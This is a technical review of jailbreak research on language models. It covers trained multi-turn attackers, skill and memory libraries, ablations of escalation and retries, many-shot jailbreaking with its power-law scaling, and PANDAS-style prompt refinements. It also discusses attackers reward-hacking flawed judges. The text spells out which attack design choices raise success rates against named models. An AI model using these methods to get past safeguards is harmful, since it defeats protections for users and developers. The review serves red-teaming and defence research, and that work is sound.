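An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two attacks with the same goal get similar numbers even when their strategies have nothing in common. In one test by Song and colleagues, pairs with the same goal but different strategies had a similarity of 0.65, while pairs with the same strategy but different goals had 0.35. CoFiBreak therefore removes the part of the representation that identifies the goal before comparing two attacks.

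When trained and tested against Llama 3.1 8B, CoFiBreak matched SEMA's 98.1% success rate on HarmBench over ten attempts and was slightly behind on a single attempt (68.6% to 70.6%). Its diversity score was 0.36, against 0.20 for SEMA. CoFiBreak beat SEMA on AdvBench, but HarmBench is the fairer test because most of the AdvBench behaviours were in CoFiBreak's training data.

The effectiveness threshold is essential because the easiest way for an attacker to vary its messages is to write strange ones that don't work. In an ablation on 30 behaviours, lowering the threshold to zero, so that even barely effective attacks could receive the variety rewards, raised diversity from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut single-attempt success from 66.7% to 41.3%. Removing the fine-level reward lowered diversity to 0.18.

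### Keeping a record instead

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Saban and Zagula, 2025) keeps a record of successful attacks that persists between sessions. After each success, it matches the attack's wording against 28 categories of technique and stores the result with the target, the turn and the judge's score. It then ranks the techniques by how often and how well they have worked, especially on the same target at a similar stage, and adds the top five to the attacker model's instructions.

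AutoAdv succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on 95 of 100 behaviours within six turns, and on 89 without its record of earlier attempts. That difference could easily be chance. Removing the human-written example attacks from the attacker's instructions cut the number to 78, so AutoAdv's success seems to depend more on those examples than on what it learned from its own attempts.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, store whole methods. Their library begins with 16 published ways of rewriting a harmful request, each packaged as a "skill" with instructions for its use. Every attempt is a single prompt, so this is learning across repeated attempts and not within a conversation. The program decides which skill to try next by computing, for each skill and category of harm,

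$$\bar z + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $\bar z$ is the skill's average score so far, $n$ is the number of times the program has tried it in that category, and $N$ is the number of tries of all skills in the category. The second term favours skills with a short track record, and $\beta$ sets how much.

With at most ten attempts, this ordering succeeded on 72.0% of AdvBench behaviours, averaged over eight targets, compared with 63.9% for a random order. On HarmBench the figures were 68.1% and 60.7%. The ordering also saved about two queries per behaviour. Both orders draw on the same skills, so the difference is good evidence that remembering scores helps.

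In a second stage, the program groups its failures, looks for common causes and writes new skills by revising, combining or inventing methods. It keeps any skill that succeeds on at least one unsolved behaviour. Averaged over five targets, the AdvBench success rate was 56.7% before this stage and 74.2% after it. On HarmBench it was 54.5% before and 67.9% after. But the earlier figures are for ten attempts and the later ones for up to thirty. Wen and colleagues also tested two older methods that build no skill library, TAP and ReNeLLM, which gained between 11 and 18 points from the same increase in attempts. The clearest sign that new skills matter comes from GPT-5.4 on AdvBench, where JailbreakSkill rose from 13.9% to 62.5% while TAP and ReNeLLM gained 9 and 16 points.

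*Reject, Remember, Retry* is about refusals, and its memory lasts for only one run. A judge gives each reply a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score is no higher than the best so far, the program deletes the exchange from the target's history and retries, within a limited budget. A language model adds what was tried, and why it failed, to a short summary, which the attacker reads in place of the full transcript. Crescendo's attacker also remembers refused questions. What Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, add is a test of how much this matters:

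| Version | Success rate over five runs |
|---|---|
| Full method | 51.1% |
| Full transcript plus the judge's reasons for each rejection, no summary | 48.3% |
| Deletes rejected turns and forgets them | 36.1% |
| Never deletes a turn | 35.6% |

Deleting refusals from the target's conversation history barely helps if the attacker keeps no record of them either, presumably because it then repeats similar mistakes. Recording why an attempt failed adds 12 to 15 percentage points to the success rate, and the form of the record hardly matters. These figures are averages of two tests, GPT-4o on HarmBench and Llama 3 8B on Crescendo's own tasks. Crescendo has only 15 tasks, so one more success on them would move the average by about three points, and both target models are old.

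The same experiments cast doubt on using a judge's score to measure progress. On HarmBench, a run whose latest reply scored above 20 was two to five times as likely to succeed later as one still below that level, but further increases in the score raised that likelihood little. Runs that got stuck above 80 later succeeded only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for runs that peaked between 40 and 60. This is partly due to the program's own rule, since a turn that must beat a score of 90 will nearly always be rejected. Novikova and colleagues conclude that the score works as a rough threshold, which agrees with TROJail's finding that harmfulness jumps only at the end.

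### Cost and data

| Attacker | What it retains | Starting material | Reported cost | Judge that guides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROJail | New weights | 520 harmful requests | About 25 hours of training on four GPUs | HarmBench classifier |
| MJ | New weights | The same requests | About 11 hours of training | Qwen3Guard |
| CoFiBreak | New weights | 80% of the same requests | About $24 in API fees per training run, besides computing | GPT-4.1-mini |
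| AutoAdv | Techniques that worked | Human-written examples and strategies | Up to six turns per behaviour | GPT-4o-mini |
| JailbreakSkill | Skills, scores and failures | 16 published methods | Up to 30 target queries per behaviour | GPT-4o |
| Reject, Remember, Retry | A summary of the current run | No earlier attacks | Up to 20 target queries per run | CompassJudge-32B |

These attackers take a lot of computation to train but little to run. MJ goes through 520 requests twice and holds ten five-turn conversations on each request per pass, which requires about 52,000 replies from the target. That is manageable with an open-weight model on one's own hardware, and all three groups trained against such models. TROJail's attackers also work, though unevenly, on targets that weren't used in training. Once trained, they need an average of 6.5 calls per attack across all the models involved, compared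 with about 29 for X-Teaming. CoFiBreak needs even less computation because it writes all its messages in advance, in about 0.05 seconds per attack, but this means it can't react to the target's replies.

A written record requires no training, so a program can build one directly from attacks on a closed model, as JailbreakSkill did with GPT-5.4. But each new attack still needs calls to the models that plan, rewrite and judge. A person can also read the record and delete a bad entry, which is easier than finding a learned flaw in a model's weights.

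### Learning to satisfy a flawed judge

Both kinds of attacker learn from what the judge scores as a success, so they can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge for the vanishing coin gives full marks to any confident list of steps involving a coin and two hands. The attacker might find messages that get the target to describe how to polish a coin, or to invent a method for a fictional magician that would never work on a stage. These answers get full marks, so training makes such messages more likely, and the measured success rate rises even though the target reveals no real secrets. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score should measure.

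AutoAdv's scoring rule shows how easily a gap can arise. Its judge rates how convincing ($C$) and how specific ($L$) a reply is, each from 1 to 5, and sets $R$ to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The attack succeeds if

$$\frac{C + L + 5(1-R)}{15} > 0.5.$$

A reply that doesn't refuse therefore passes with only a 2 on one scale and a 1 on the other. A refusal also passes if the judge rates it 4 on both scales, which might happen when the model explains politely and in detail why it won't help. Reddy and colleagues use this score both to steer the attack and to report its success, so a false success would enter the record as a proven technique and also be included in the final count.

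JailbreakSkill uses a stricter judge, which accepts only the top mark on a five-point scale, but it adds a new skill to its library after one apparent success. If the judge wrongly passed 1% of failed attempts, a useless skill tried on 100 unsolved behaviours would have about a 63% chance of being added.

None of the six studies documents an attacker that learned to exploit its judge, and there is some evidence that the trained attackers did not. TROJail uses the HarmBench classifier for both training and testing, the arrangement most at risk of such exploitation, so Xiong and colleagues had other models re-judge its attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate was 84.5% with the original classifier, 82.5% with GPT-5.1 and 89.0% with Gemini 3 Pro. For X-Teaming, which was not trained with the classifier, the corresponding rates were 77.0%, 68.5% and 64.0%. If TROJail had mainly learned to fool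 the classifier, its rate should have fallen more than X-Teaming's under the new judges. MJ avoids using the same judge for both purposes by training with one and testing with another.

The choice of training judge still affects how well the attacker performs. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the HarmBench classifier with Llama Guard 3 during training, success on HarmBench dropped from 84.5% to 68.5%, and with ShieldGemma it dropped to 38.5%. They attribute this to the smaller size of the two replacements. It may also be that such models flag harmful content without checking whether it answers the request, which is how the same researchers explain Llama Guard's weaker agreement with GPT-4o. An attacker trained on such a judge could be rewarded for harmful replies on the wrong subject. Training with a guard model doesn't always lead to this problem, since MJ also used one and did well under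 the HarmBench classifier. CoFiBreak guards against it directly by multiplying its score for compliance and detail by a score for how well the reply matches the goal, so an irrelevant reply receives almost no reward.

A second judge can expose the first judge's errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. Language models that judge responses by reading them may all accept fluent instructions that are factually wrong, and an attacker that learned to elicit such instructions would pass all of these checks.

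## Which parts of a multi-turn attack make it succeed

A multi-turn attack can succeed because the attacker builds up a harmless-looking context that the target goes along with, or because each turn gives the attacker another chance to get a harmful answer. Researchers usually credit the context. Reddy and colleagues, for example, found that AutoAdv succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time with a single message, and they credited the gradual build-up. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, so such a comparison can't separate the two explanations. This calculation doesn't prove that the conversation was useless, because real tries aren't independent, since some requests are much harder than others.

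### Turns against retries

Li and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer. They put 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, to four target models in three ways. In the direct condition, the attacker made the request outright. In the persistence condition, it reworded the request slightly after a refusal and asked again, up to ten times in the same conversation. In the third condition, the attacker used Foot-in-the-Door, a method that opens with a safe, related topic and works up to the request within ten turns.

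| | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Persistence | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Asking again raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points over a direct request, while gradual escalation raised it by 39 to 62. Conversations in these two conditions were of similar length, so the number of messages can't explain the difference.

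However, persistence is a weak form of retrying, because the rewordings are minor and every refusal stays in the context window, where it gives the target a pattern of refusing to follow. A more capable attacker would start a new conversation each time and use what it learned from the refusals. PAIR works this way, and *Not All Turns Matter* compares it with multi-turn attacks under the same limit of five messages. The table shows success rates on HarmBench, including those for AutoDAN-Turbo, which also sends single prompts but draws on strategies it worked out beforehand.

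| Attack | Type | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single prompts | 34.6% | 35.2% | 3.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single prompts | 71.1% | 46.5% | 3.8% |
| Crescendo | Conversation | 64.2% | 22.6% | 10.7% |
| ActorAttack | Conversation | 34.6% | 29.6% | 40.9% |
| X-Teaming | Conversation | 46.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |

Against Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR did better than Crescendo and ActorAttack and almost as well as X-Teaming. AutoDAN-Turbo beat all four. Against gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, single prompts almost never worked, while ActorAttack and X-Teaming succeeded more than a third of the time. So a few well-informed retries seem able to replace a conversation against some models but not others.

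This is consistent with the persistence experiment, which compared escalation with a much weaker kind of retry. But PAIR's instructions also differ from those of the multi-turn attacks. A cleaner test would give one attacker a fixed number of messages and vary only whether it sent them in one conversation or several new ones.

### The order and pace of the messages

Li and colleagues also changed the order of the messages while keeping their number constant. They used MRCJ, an attack that leads up to a harmful question with a series of auxiliary questions, each rated for malice. For the vanishing coin, a question about famous magicians might have the lowest rating, and a question about where performers hide small objects might have a higher one. They arranged the auxiliary questions in rising order of malice or in random order, or used only mild questions. Each series led up to one of 50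 requests from AdvBench.

Averaged over seven target models, attacks succeeded 89% of the time when the questions grew more malicious, 77% when all the questions were mild, and 60% when the order was random. The random order is the most informative comparison because it covers the same range of malice as the rising order.

These averages combine very different results for individual models. Against two versions of Vicuna, an early open-weight model, mild questions worked just as well as the rising order, but the random order succeeded only 24% and 28% of the time, presumably because a blunt question came too early. Against Mistral, even the random order always worked. Against Llama 3, the rising order succeeded 82% of the time and each alternative less than half the time. So with the weaker models it was often enough to avoid asking a blunt question too early, while Llama 3 was much more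 vulnerable when the questions escalated. All seven models are now old, so these percentages may not hold for current ones.

The best pace also depends on the target. In another test, every conversation reached the same final level of malice in four steps, but the pattern of step sizes varied. Equal steps had the highest average success rate, at 90%. Against Llama 3, pausing at the second step and making the biggest jump at the end raised the success rate from 68% to 96%. Against Qwen2, the same change lowered it from 100% to 28%.

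*Not All Turns Matter* found a similar pattern in conversations that a trained attacker had written without any such schedule. Successful conversations usually began with safe messages and became more harmful later. Failed ones tended either to become harmful too early or to stay harmless to the end. Attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

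### How much of the conversation the target needs

Even in a well-ordered conversation, many turns are dispensable. In another experiment, *Not All Turns Matter* removed one earlier exchange at a time from successful attacks, sent the same final message and let the target answer again. The new answer was still harmful for 52.9% of the removed turns and no longer harmful for the other 47.1%. The second figure may be too high, because a target can also change its answer by chance.

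Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, instead removed the beginning of each attack and sent only its last few messages in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. They looked for the shortest ending that still reached the original score. For successful X-Teaming and TROJail attacks of three or more turns, this ending contained about 50–60% of the messages on average. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the second message alone. These estimates of how many messages an attack needs may be somewhat low, because the method tries several lengths and keeps the shortest one that works, so a short ending may succeed by chance.

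The discarded turns may still have helped the attacker find the later messages. A tester might need two turns to discover that the target responds freely about stage props, and could then open the next conversation with props. The first two turns would then have worked much like earlier attempts, giving the attacker information rather than giving the target context it needed. Crediting an attack's success to the conversation and crediting it to the extra chances are therefore partly overlapping explanations.

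Extra history can make an attack less likely to succeed. The same researchers took attacks that had failed after five turns and allowed them up to five more. The attacks continued from the full conversation, from the history up to the highest-scoring turn, or from only the shortest part of that history that reproduced the turn's score. Across six targets, this raised X-Teaming's success rate by an average of 8.8, 10.5 and 17.4 points, respectively. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer targets, the rate rose from 13.8% to 22.0% with the full conversation and to 33.9% with the shortest history. Finding the shortest history takes extra queries, so a larger budget may account for part of the gain. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a long conversation weakens a model's defences through length alone.

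### Swapping parts between attacks

Zhang and colleagues swapped modules between five attacks to see which ones affected success. They began with Crescendo against GPT-4o and replaced its prompt generation with that of each of the other four attacks. They kept the best version, then did the same with refinement and finally with flow control. Each version was limited to five turns, 20 interactions and three retries per turn, and could not restart. Every replacement for Crescendo's prompt generation lowered the success rate substantially. Changes to refinement and flow control had smaller effects, and the best choices improved on the original.

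The researchers had to simplify some of the attacks to make their parts interchangeable. They limited Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker to drafting one sequence of messages each instead of several. The test may therefore underestimate how much planned messages help, and it covered only one target.

There is better evidence that an attack can work well without reading the target's replies. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker to write a whole conversation in advance. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacker succeeded 80.1% of the time on AdvBench, averaged over three targets, and beat every template-based multi-turn attack in the paper's comparison. The paper argues that replies can mislead an attacker, because if the target politely changes the subject early on, the attacker's next message may follow it to a harmless topic. The comparison doesn't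 show whether ignoring replies is an advantage, since SEMA's attacker had training that the template-based attacks lacked.

#### One strategy or many

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attack needs a list of varied strategies like X-Teaming's. They gave the prompt generators of Crescendo and X-Teaming the same refinement and flow control, then ran each up to 15 times per behaviour, stopping once an attack succeeded. X-Teaming used a new strategy in each run, while Crescendo kept the same one and relied on randomness in the attacker model's output to make every conversation different. Crescendo had most of its successes in the first few runs and X-Teaming caught up more slowly, but they finished with about the same success rate.

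One reason may be that X-Teaming's strategies differ mainly at the start. On Llama 3 70B, opening messages from different runs had an average similarity of 0.76 for X-Teaming and 0.78 for Crescendo, but over all turns both averaged 0.78. The conversations may converge because they all have to reach the same request. Repeating one strategy with only random variation also worked as well as trying many, which shows the value of extra attempts.

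Li and colleagues found that how an attack chooses among its plans affects its success rate. They built three versions of X-Teaming with the same limits on turns and retries. The first followed a single plan. The second had several plans and chose among them by their scores, which raised the success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points across four targets. In the third, a language model read the full conversation and decided what to do next, which added another 10 to 18 points. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash, the success rate rose from 27% to 34% and then to 47%. Several things changed at each step, so the gains can't be attributed to any single component. But for an attacker without special training, using the target's replies well seems at least as valuable as having more plans.

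#### A recombined attack

Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The result, CrescendoX, beat both of its source attacks on 19 of 21 targets. Its median lead over the better of the two was about 14 points. A few of the results show the range:

| Target | CrescendoX | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65.4% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
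| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0.6% |

CrescendoX differs from Crescendo only in refinement and flow control, and from X-Teaming only in prompt generation (how it chooses a strategy and writes its messages), so comparing it with both gives a second estimate of what each part contributes. Across the 21 targets, X-Teaming's refinement and flow control improved Crescendo by a median of 14 points, while Crescendo's prompt generation improved X-Teaming by a median of 21. Prompt generation still matters more, but the other two modules matter more than they did on GPT-4o, where they added less than six points. Crescendo's prompt generation improved X-Teaming by only 2.5 points on GPT-4o, so a module's value seems to depend on which others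 it is combined with.

Both exceptions are Claude models, on which X-Teaming rarely succeeded. X-Teaming's strict rule for advancing may use up the budget on early retries when the target keeps refusing. This is a guess, and the difference between CrescendoX and Crescendo on Haiku 4.5 was only five behaviours out of 159.

*AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) provides further evidence on flow control. In its system, a language model called the auditor runs existing attacks and decides which exchanges remain in the target's history. On 200 HarmBench behaviours, X-Teaming succeeded 65.0% of the time on its own and 76.0% when run by the auditor. The auditor's version succeeded on 47 behaviours where the original failed, and in 36 of those cases it first deleted at least one exchange. The original succeeded on 25 behaviours where the auditor's version failed. Deleting failed exchanges probably helped,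 but the auditor also made other decisions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from deletion.

### When the target can use tools

The experiments so far involved targets that only wrote text, but many deployed models can also call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Dou and Yang gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of simulated tools and repeated three attacks on the same 200 behaviours, with up to seven turns and three retries per turn.

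| Attack | Text only | With tools | Behaviours gained | Behaviours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 51.0% | 56.0% | 42 | 32 |
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% | 11 | 37 |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

Readers can compare the two settings for each attack, but not one attack with another, because Crescendo had a different judge prompt. ActorAttack's improvement is also uncertain. Its outcome changed on 74 behaviours, with 42 gains and 32 losses, and a split like that could easily arise by chance. For the other two attacks, losses outnumber gains by too much for chance to be an easy explanation.

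Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the story that Crescendo and X-Teaming build up. The calls and their results add structured text to the conversation and take up space in the context window. ActorAttack does more of its planning at the start, and they think tools may make its invented scenario feel more concrete. Some of the results fit this account. Crescendo lost 23.5 points on misinformation and 21.1 on harassment, where a gradual build-up might matter. But ActorAttack also lost 14.7 points on misinformation, despite its early planning.

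They did not test this explanation, and parts of it are doubtful. Seven turns should fit easily into Llama 3.1 8B's context window, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main problem. The idea that X-Teaming needs an unbroken story is also hard to reconcile with the finding that about half of its messages are often enough to reproduce a success. Tools might instead disrupt the attacker's search by making the replies less useful for deciding what to ask next. A small model might also use the tools poorly and give worse answers as a result. Replacing the tool calls with irrelevant text of the same length would help separate these possibilities, and repeating the test on a stronger model would show whether the effect is specific to Llama 3.1 8B.

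## Many-shot jailbreaking and its scaling law

Many-shot attacks are easier to study than real conversations because nothing in the prompt depends on the target's replies. Researchers can add shots while keeping everything else fixed and measure how the target's resistance changes.

### How the original study built its prompts

Anil and colleagues needed hundreds of examples of an assistant answering questions it should refuse, and a helpful-only model wrote most of them. For each of four categories from AI companies' usage policies, the researchers gave the model a description and about three sample questions, and it wrote roughly 2,500 more questions, along with compliant answers. They then removed duplicates and read 200 questions per category to confirm that a direct answer would be harmful.

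A script shuffled the question-and-answer pairs and assembled them into prompts. It made shorter prompts by cutting pairs from the beginning of a long one, so prompts of different lengths ended with the same material. Differences in results between lengths therefore don't come from one prompt happening to end with an easier question.

The team used three test sets:

- The first consists of harmful requests about violence and hatred, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods.
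- The second consists of yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. Here the harmful answer is a single word.
- The third consists of 568 harmless questions on everyday subjects, such as buying a guitar. In the shots the assistant answers such questions with abuse, and the attack succeeds if the target insults the user too.

For the harmful requests, the judge was Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen labeled examples. It was right on about 98% of 2,000 answers that people had labeled. With Claude 2.0 also as the target, the success rates were:

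| Shots | Violence and hatred | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues say the attack works consistently with 256 shots. That somewhat overstates the results for these requests, since the success rates at 205 shots range from 39% to 73%. The claim fits the other two test sets better. With more than 128 shots, Claude 2.0 gave the harmful answer to nearly all the personality questions. It insulted users more than half the time after about eight shots and more than 90% of the time after 256.

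### Negative log-likelihood and the power law

A success rate says little about a target that almost always refuses. If the chance of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with a few hundred prompts will very probably record zero both times. Anil and colleagues therefore also took harmful answers they already had and measured how probable the target found them. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer $a^*$ to the final question $q^*$, after $n$ shots, is

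$$\text{NLL} = -\ln P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n, q^*).$$

A lower NLL means a more probable answer. An answer with a probability of one in a million has an NLL of 13.8, one with a probability of 1% has 4.6, and a certain answer has zero. Measuring NLL requires access to the target's probabilities, which is why the team left out Google's models. But it takes little compute, because a model processing a long prompt computes the probability of every answer in it given the preceding text. One pass over a prompt therefore gives the NLL at every number of shots up to the prompt's full length.

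Averaged over many questions and many selections of shots, the NLL followed a power law:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLL}] = C n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

$C$ sets the starting level of the NLL, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the NLL falls as shots are added, and $K$ is a floor it cannot go below. If $K = 0$, taking logarithms gives $\ln \text{NLL} = \ln C - \alpha \ln n$, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. Its intercept is $\ln C$, the value at one shot, and its slope is $-\alpha$.

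Suppose that $K = 0$ and an attack counts as working once the NLL falls to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. The number of shots needed is then $n = (C/1)^{1/\alpha}$. With some invented values:

| $C$ | $\alpha$ | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | $4^2 = 16$ |
| 8 | 0.5 | $8^2 = 64$ |
| 4 | 0.25 | $4^4 = 256$ |

Doubling $C$ multiplies the number of shots an attack needs by $2^{1/\alpha}$, while halving $\alpha$ squares it. If an attack needs 100 shots at $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling $C$ raises the requirement to 400, and halving $\alpha$ raises it to 10,000. A defence that only raises the intercept therefore multiplies the required shots by a fixed factor, which a longer context window can offset. This is why Anil and colleagues were worried to find that safety training mostly raised the intercept and left the exponent unchanged.

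A higher floor $K$ also helps the defender. With $C = 4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0.5$, the attack needs 64 shots instead of 16. If $K$ is 1 or more, the attack never reaches the threshold.

The law also explains why the attack can seem to switch on suddenly. In the first row of the table, the NLL at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 shots is 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The corresponding probabilities are about 2%, 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%. A researcher who tests only a very short prompt and a very long one would see this steady decline in the NLL as a jump from failure to success.

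However, a threshold of 1 makes sense only for very short answers, such as the yes or no in the personality tests. Anil and colleagues add up the NLL over every token of an answer, and for the long answers to harmful requests the total stayed in the hundreds even at shot counts where Claude 2.0 often complied. The total can stay that high because it measures how improbable one exact wording is, and a model that would explain the vanishing coin could do so in countless ways, each very improbable on its own.

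In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B more and more harmful shots. The NLL fell steadily, but the success rate stayed near zero at most shot counts. The scaling law describes how the probability of a given answer changes, not the point at which the model will stop refusing.

### Why the curve might have this shape

Anil and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose the early layers of the network condense each shot $i$ into a vector $v_i$, and a later component averages them into $h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum v_i$. The rest of the network sees only this average and the final question. As $n$ grows, the average settles towards its expected value $\bar v$, and the variance of its random error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If $f$ gives the probability of a harmful answer and $x$ represents the question, a Taylor expansion yields

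$$\mathbb{E}[f(x + h_n)] \approx f(x + \bar v) + \frac{c}{n},$$

where $c$ depends on the curvature of $f$ and on how much the shots differ from one another. The first-order term vanishes because the errors average out to zero. The success probability thus approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1. This accounts for the general shape but not for the measured exponents, which differ between models.

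The plain power law can't be exactly right, because $n^{-\alpha}$ is infinite when there are no shots. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues replace $n$ with $1 + n/n_c$, where $n_c$ is another fitted constant, and get a better fit for small numbers of shots. Some of the improvement may come from having an extra constant to fit.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found that a different formula fits just as well as a power law. Their formula has separate terms for the probability the model assigns to a task before seeing any examples and for how efficiently it learns from them. This resembles the earlier picture of a model as a mixture of a safe and a harmful answerer. They also suppressed a behaviour through fine-tuning, and their formula accurately predicted when shots would bring it back. Since both formulas fit, a good fit to a power law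 is weak evidence for any one mechanism. Power laws also describe in-context learning on harmless tasks, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fits them to repeated jailbreak attempts on most of the models it covers.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for the effect in the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They placed between 1 and 16 shots before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations at the last token. They then plotted these activations along directions that separate ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones. With one shot, the request's activations lay among those of the harmful prompts. Each doubling of the number of shots moved the activations further away, and with 16 shots they were on the harmless side.

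They interpret this drift as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, in which reading harmful examples changes the model's behaviour much as training on them would. The measurements are suggestive, but the derivation is less convincing than they claim because it starts by assuming that the examples act like a training step. Their formula also averages over the examples instead of adding them up. Unless the step size grows with the number of examples, a hundred similar examples would then move the model no further than ten, and the formula would not explain why more examples have a larger effect.

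### Topic, format and model size

An attacker may not have examples of the kind of answer they want, such as dangerous technical knowledge they are trying to obtain. Anil and colleagues tested whether shots on other subjects would still work by using them before a request for help with deception. Shots about discrimination alone failed, but shots drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as the normal attack. For most other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, but success still rose as they added shots.

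One explanation is that a narrow set of examples teaches the model a narrow rule. A hundred examples of explaining card tricks might teach it only that it may explain card tricks. If the examples also cover rope tricks and mind-reading acts, the simplest rule that fits them all is that it may explain anything, including the vanishing coin trick.

The team also changed the labels that mark who is speaking. They swapped the user's and assistant's labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insult test, each change moved the intercept but hardly affected the slope. The unusual formats made the attack somewhat more effective, perhaps because safety training had used only the standard labels. A filter that looks for the standard labels would therefore be easy to evade. The model seems to learn a new format from the prompt. When the researchers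 used the names of fruits as labels, the model's internal representations of those words came to resemble those of the normal user and assistant labels within the first few shots.

In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, and therefore steeper slopes, so they needed fewer shots to reach the same probability. In the worked example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces the number of shots needed from 256 to 16. This suggests that the ability that makes large models useful also makes them more vulnerable.

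Whether the exponent changes with model size depends on the formula used to fit the data. Anil and colleagues found that a more complicated law, with the same exponent at every size, fit well on two harmless question-answering tests with an older family of models. In that law, greater size only lowers the floor. But the law failed on the psychopathy questions, so it doesn't overturn the finding about harmful answers.

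Attackers can also combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks. Adding an opening phrase of agreement to every answer raised the success rate at all lengths tested. Adding a string of characters optimised with white-box access raised it greatly when there were no shots, but much less in long prompts. The researchers suspect that such a string works only at the position it was optimised for.

Another part of the team repeated the main test with separate code on 200 HarmBench behaviours. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of them against Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for PAIR, the best black-box attack on that model in HarmBench's published results. Choosing shots from the same category as the request helped, especially when there were few shots. Shots on varied topics are a good substitute when matching ones aren't available.

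### Better examples instead of more

Researchers had already found that careful selection of examples could make up for having few of them in few-shot attacks, which typically use 8 to 16. One method inserted the special markers that separate speakers in the target's training format. It then swapped examples at random and kept each swap that made the target less likely to begin with a refusal. This search requires access to the target's next-word probabilities.

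*PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) extended the idea to longer prompts with three changes, none of which adds examples. First, the invented user thanks the assistant for an answer before asking the next question. Second, in some examples the assistant refuses, the user objects, and the assistant then complies. Third, the program chooses a separate mix of topics for each kind of request with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results so far to decide which mix to test next.

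On AdvBench, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the success rates were:

| Shots | Ordinary many-shot | PANDAS |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.1% | 20.2% |
| 16 | 16.2% | 42.7% |
| 32 | 31.9% | 61.4% |
| 64 | 45.0% | 74.2% |
| 128 | 41.9% | 57.7% |

With 16 shots, PANDAS did about as well as the ordinary attack with 128. At 64 shots, the thanks alone added 7 points, the corrected refusals 2 and the choice of topics 8. All three together added 29. The search favoured some topics, but the mixes it chose still drew on many, in line with the earlier finding about variety. The order of the examples seems to matter little, since successful prompts still worked after Ma and colleagues shuffled the examples in them.

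The comparison somewhat favours PANDAS because the researchers tried four ways of placing the new phrases and reported the best, a choice that the ordinary attack doesn't offer. The gains also vary by target model. On Qwen2.5 7B, PANDAS raised the AdvBench success rate at 128 shots only from 11.0% to 16.4%. Still, the improvement on Llama is so large and regular that this selection probably doesn't explain it.

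Ma and colleagues suggest that the changes strengthen the pattern of following instructions. They measured the share of the model's attention that went to earlier examples as it processed each new one, which indicates how heavily it drew on them. This share rose over about the first 24 examples and then levelled off, and both the thanks and the corrected refusals increased it.

Success on Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 64 shots and then fell, contrary to what one would expect from the power law. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models may make poor use of very long prompts, or that the model's developers may have trained it against many-shot attacks of a particular length.

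### Length against number of shots

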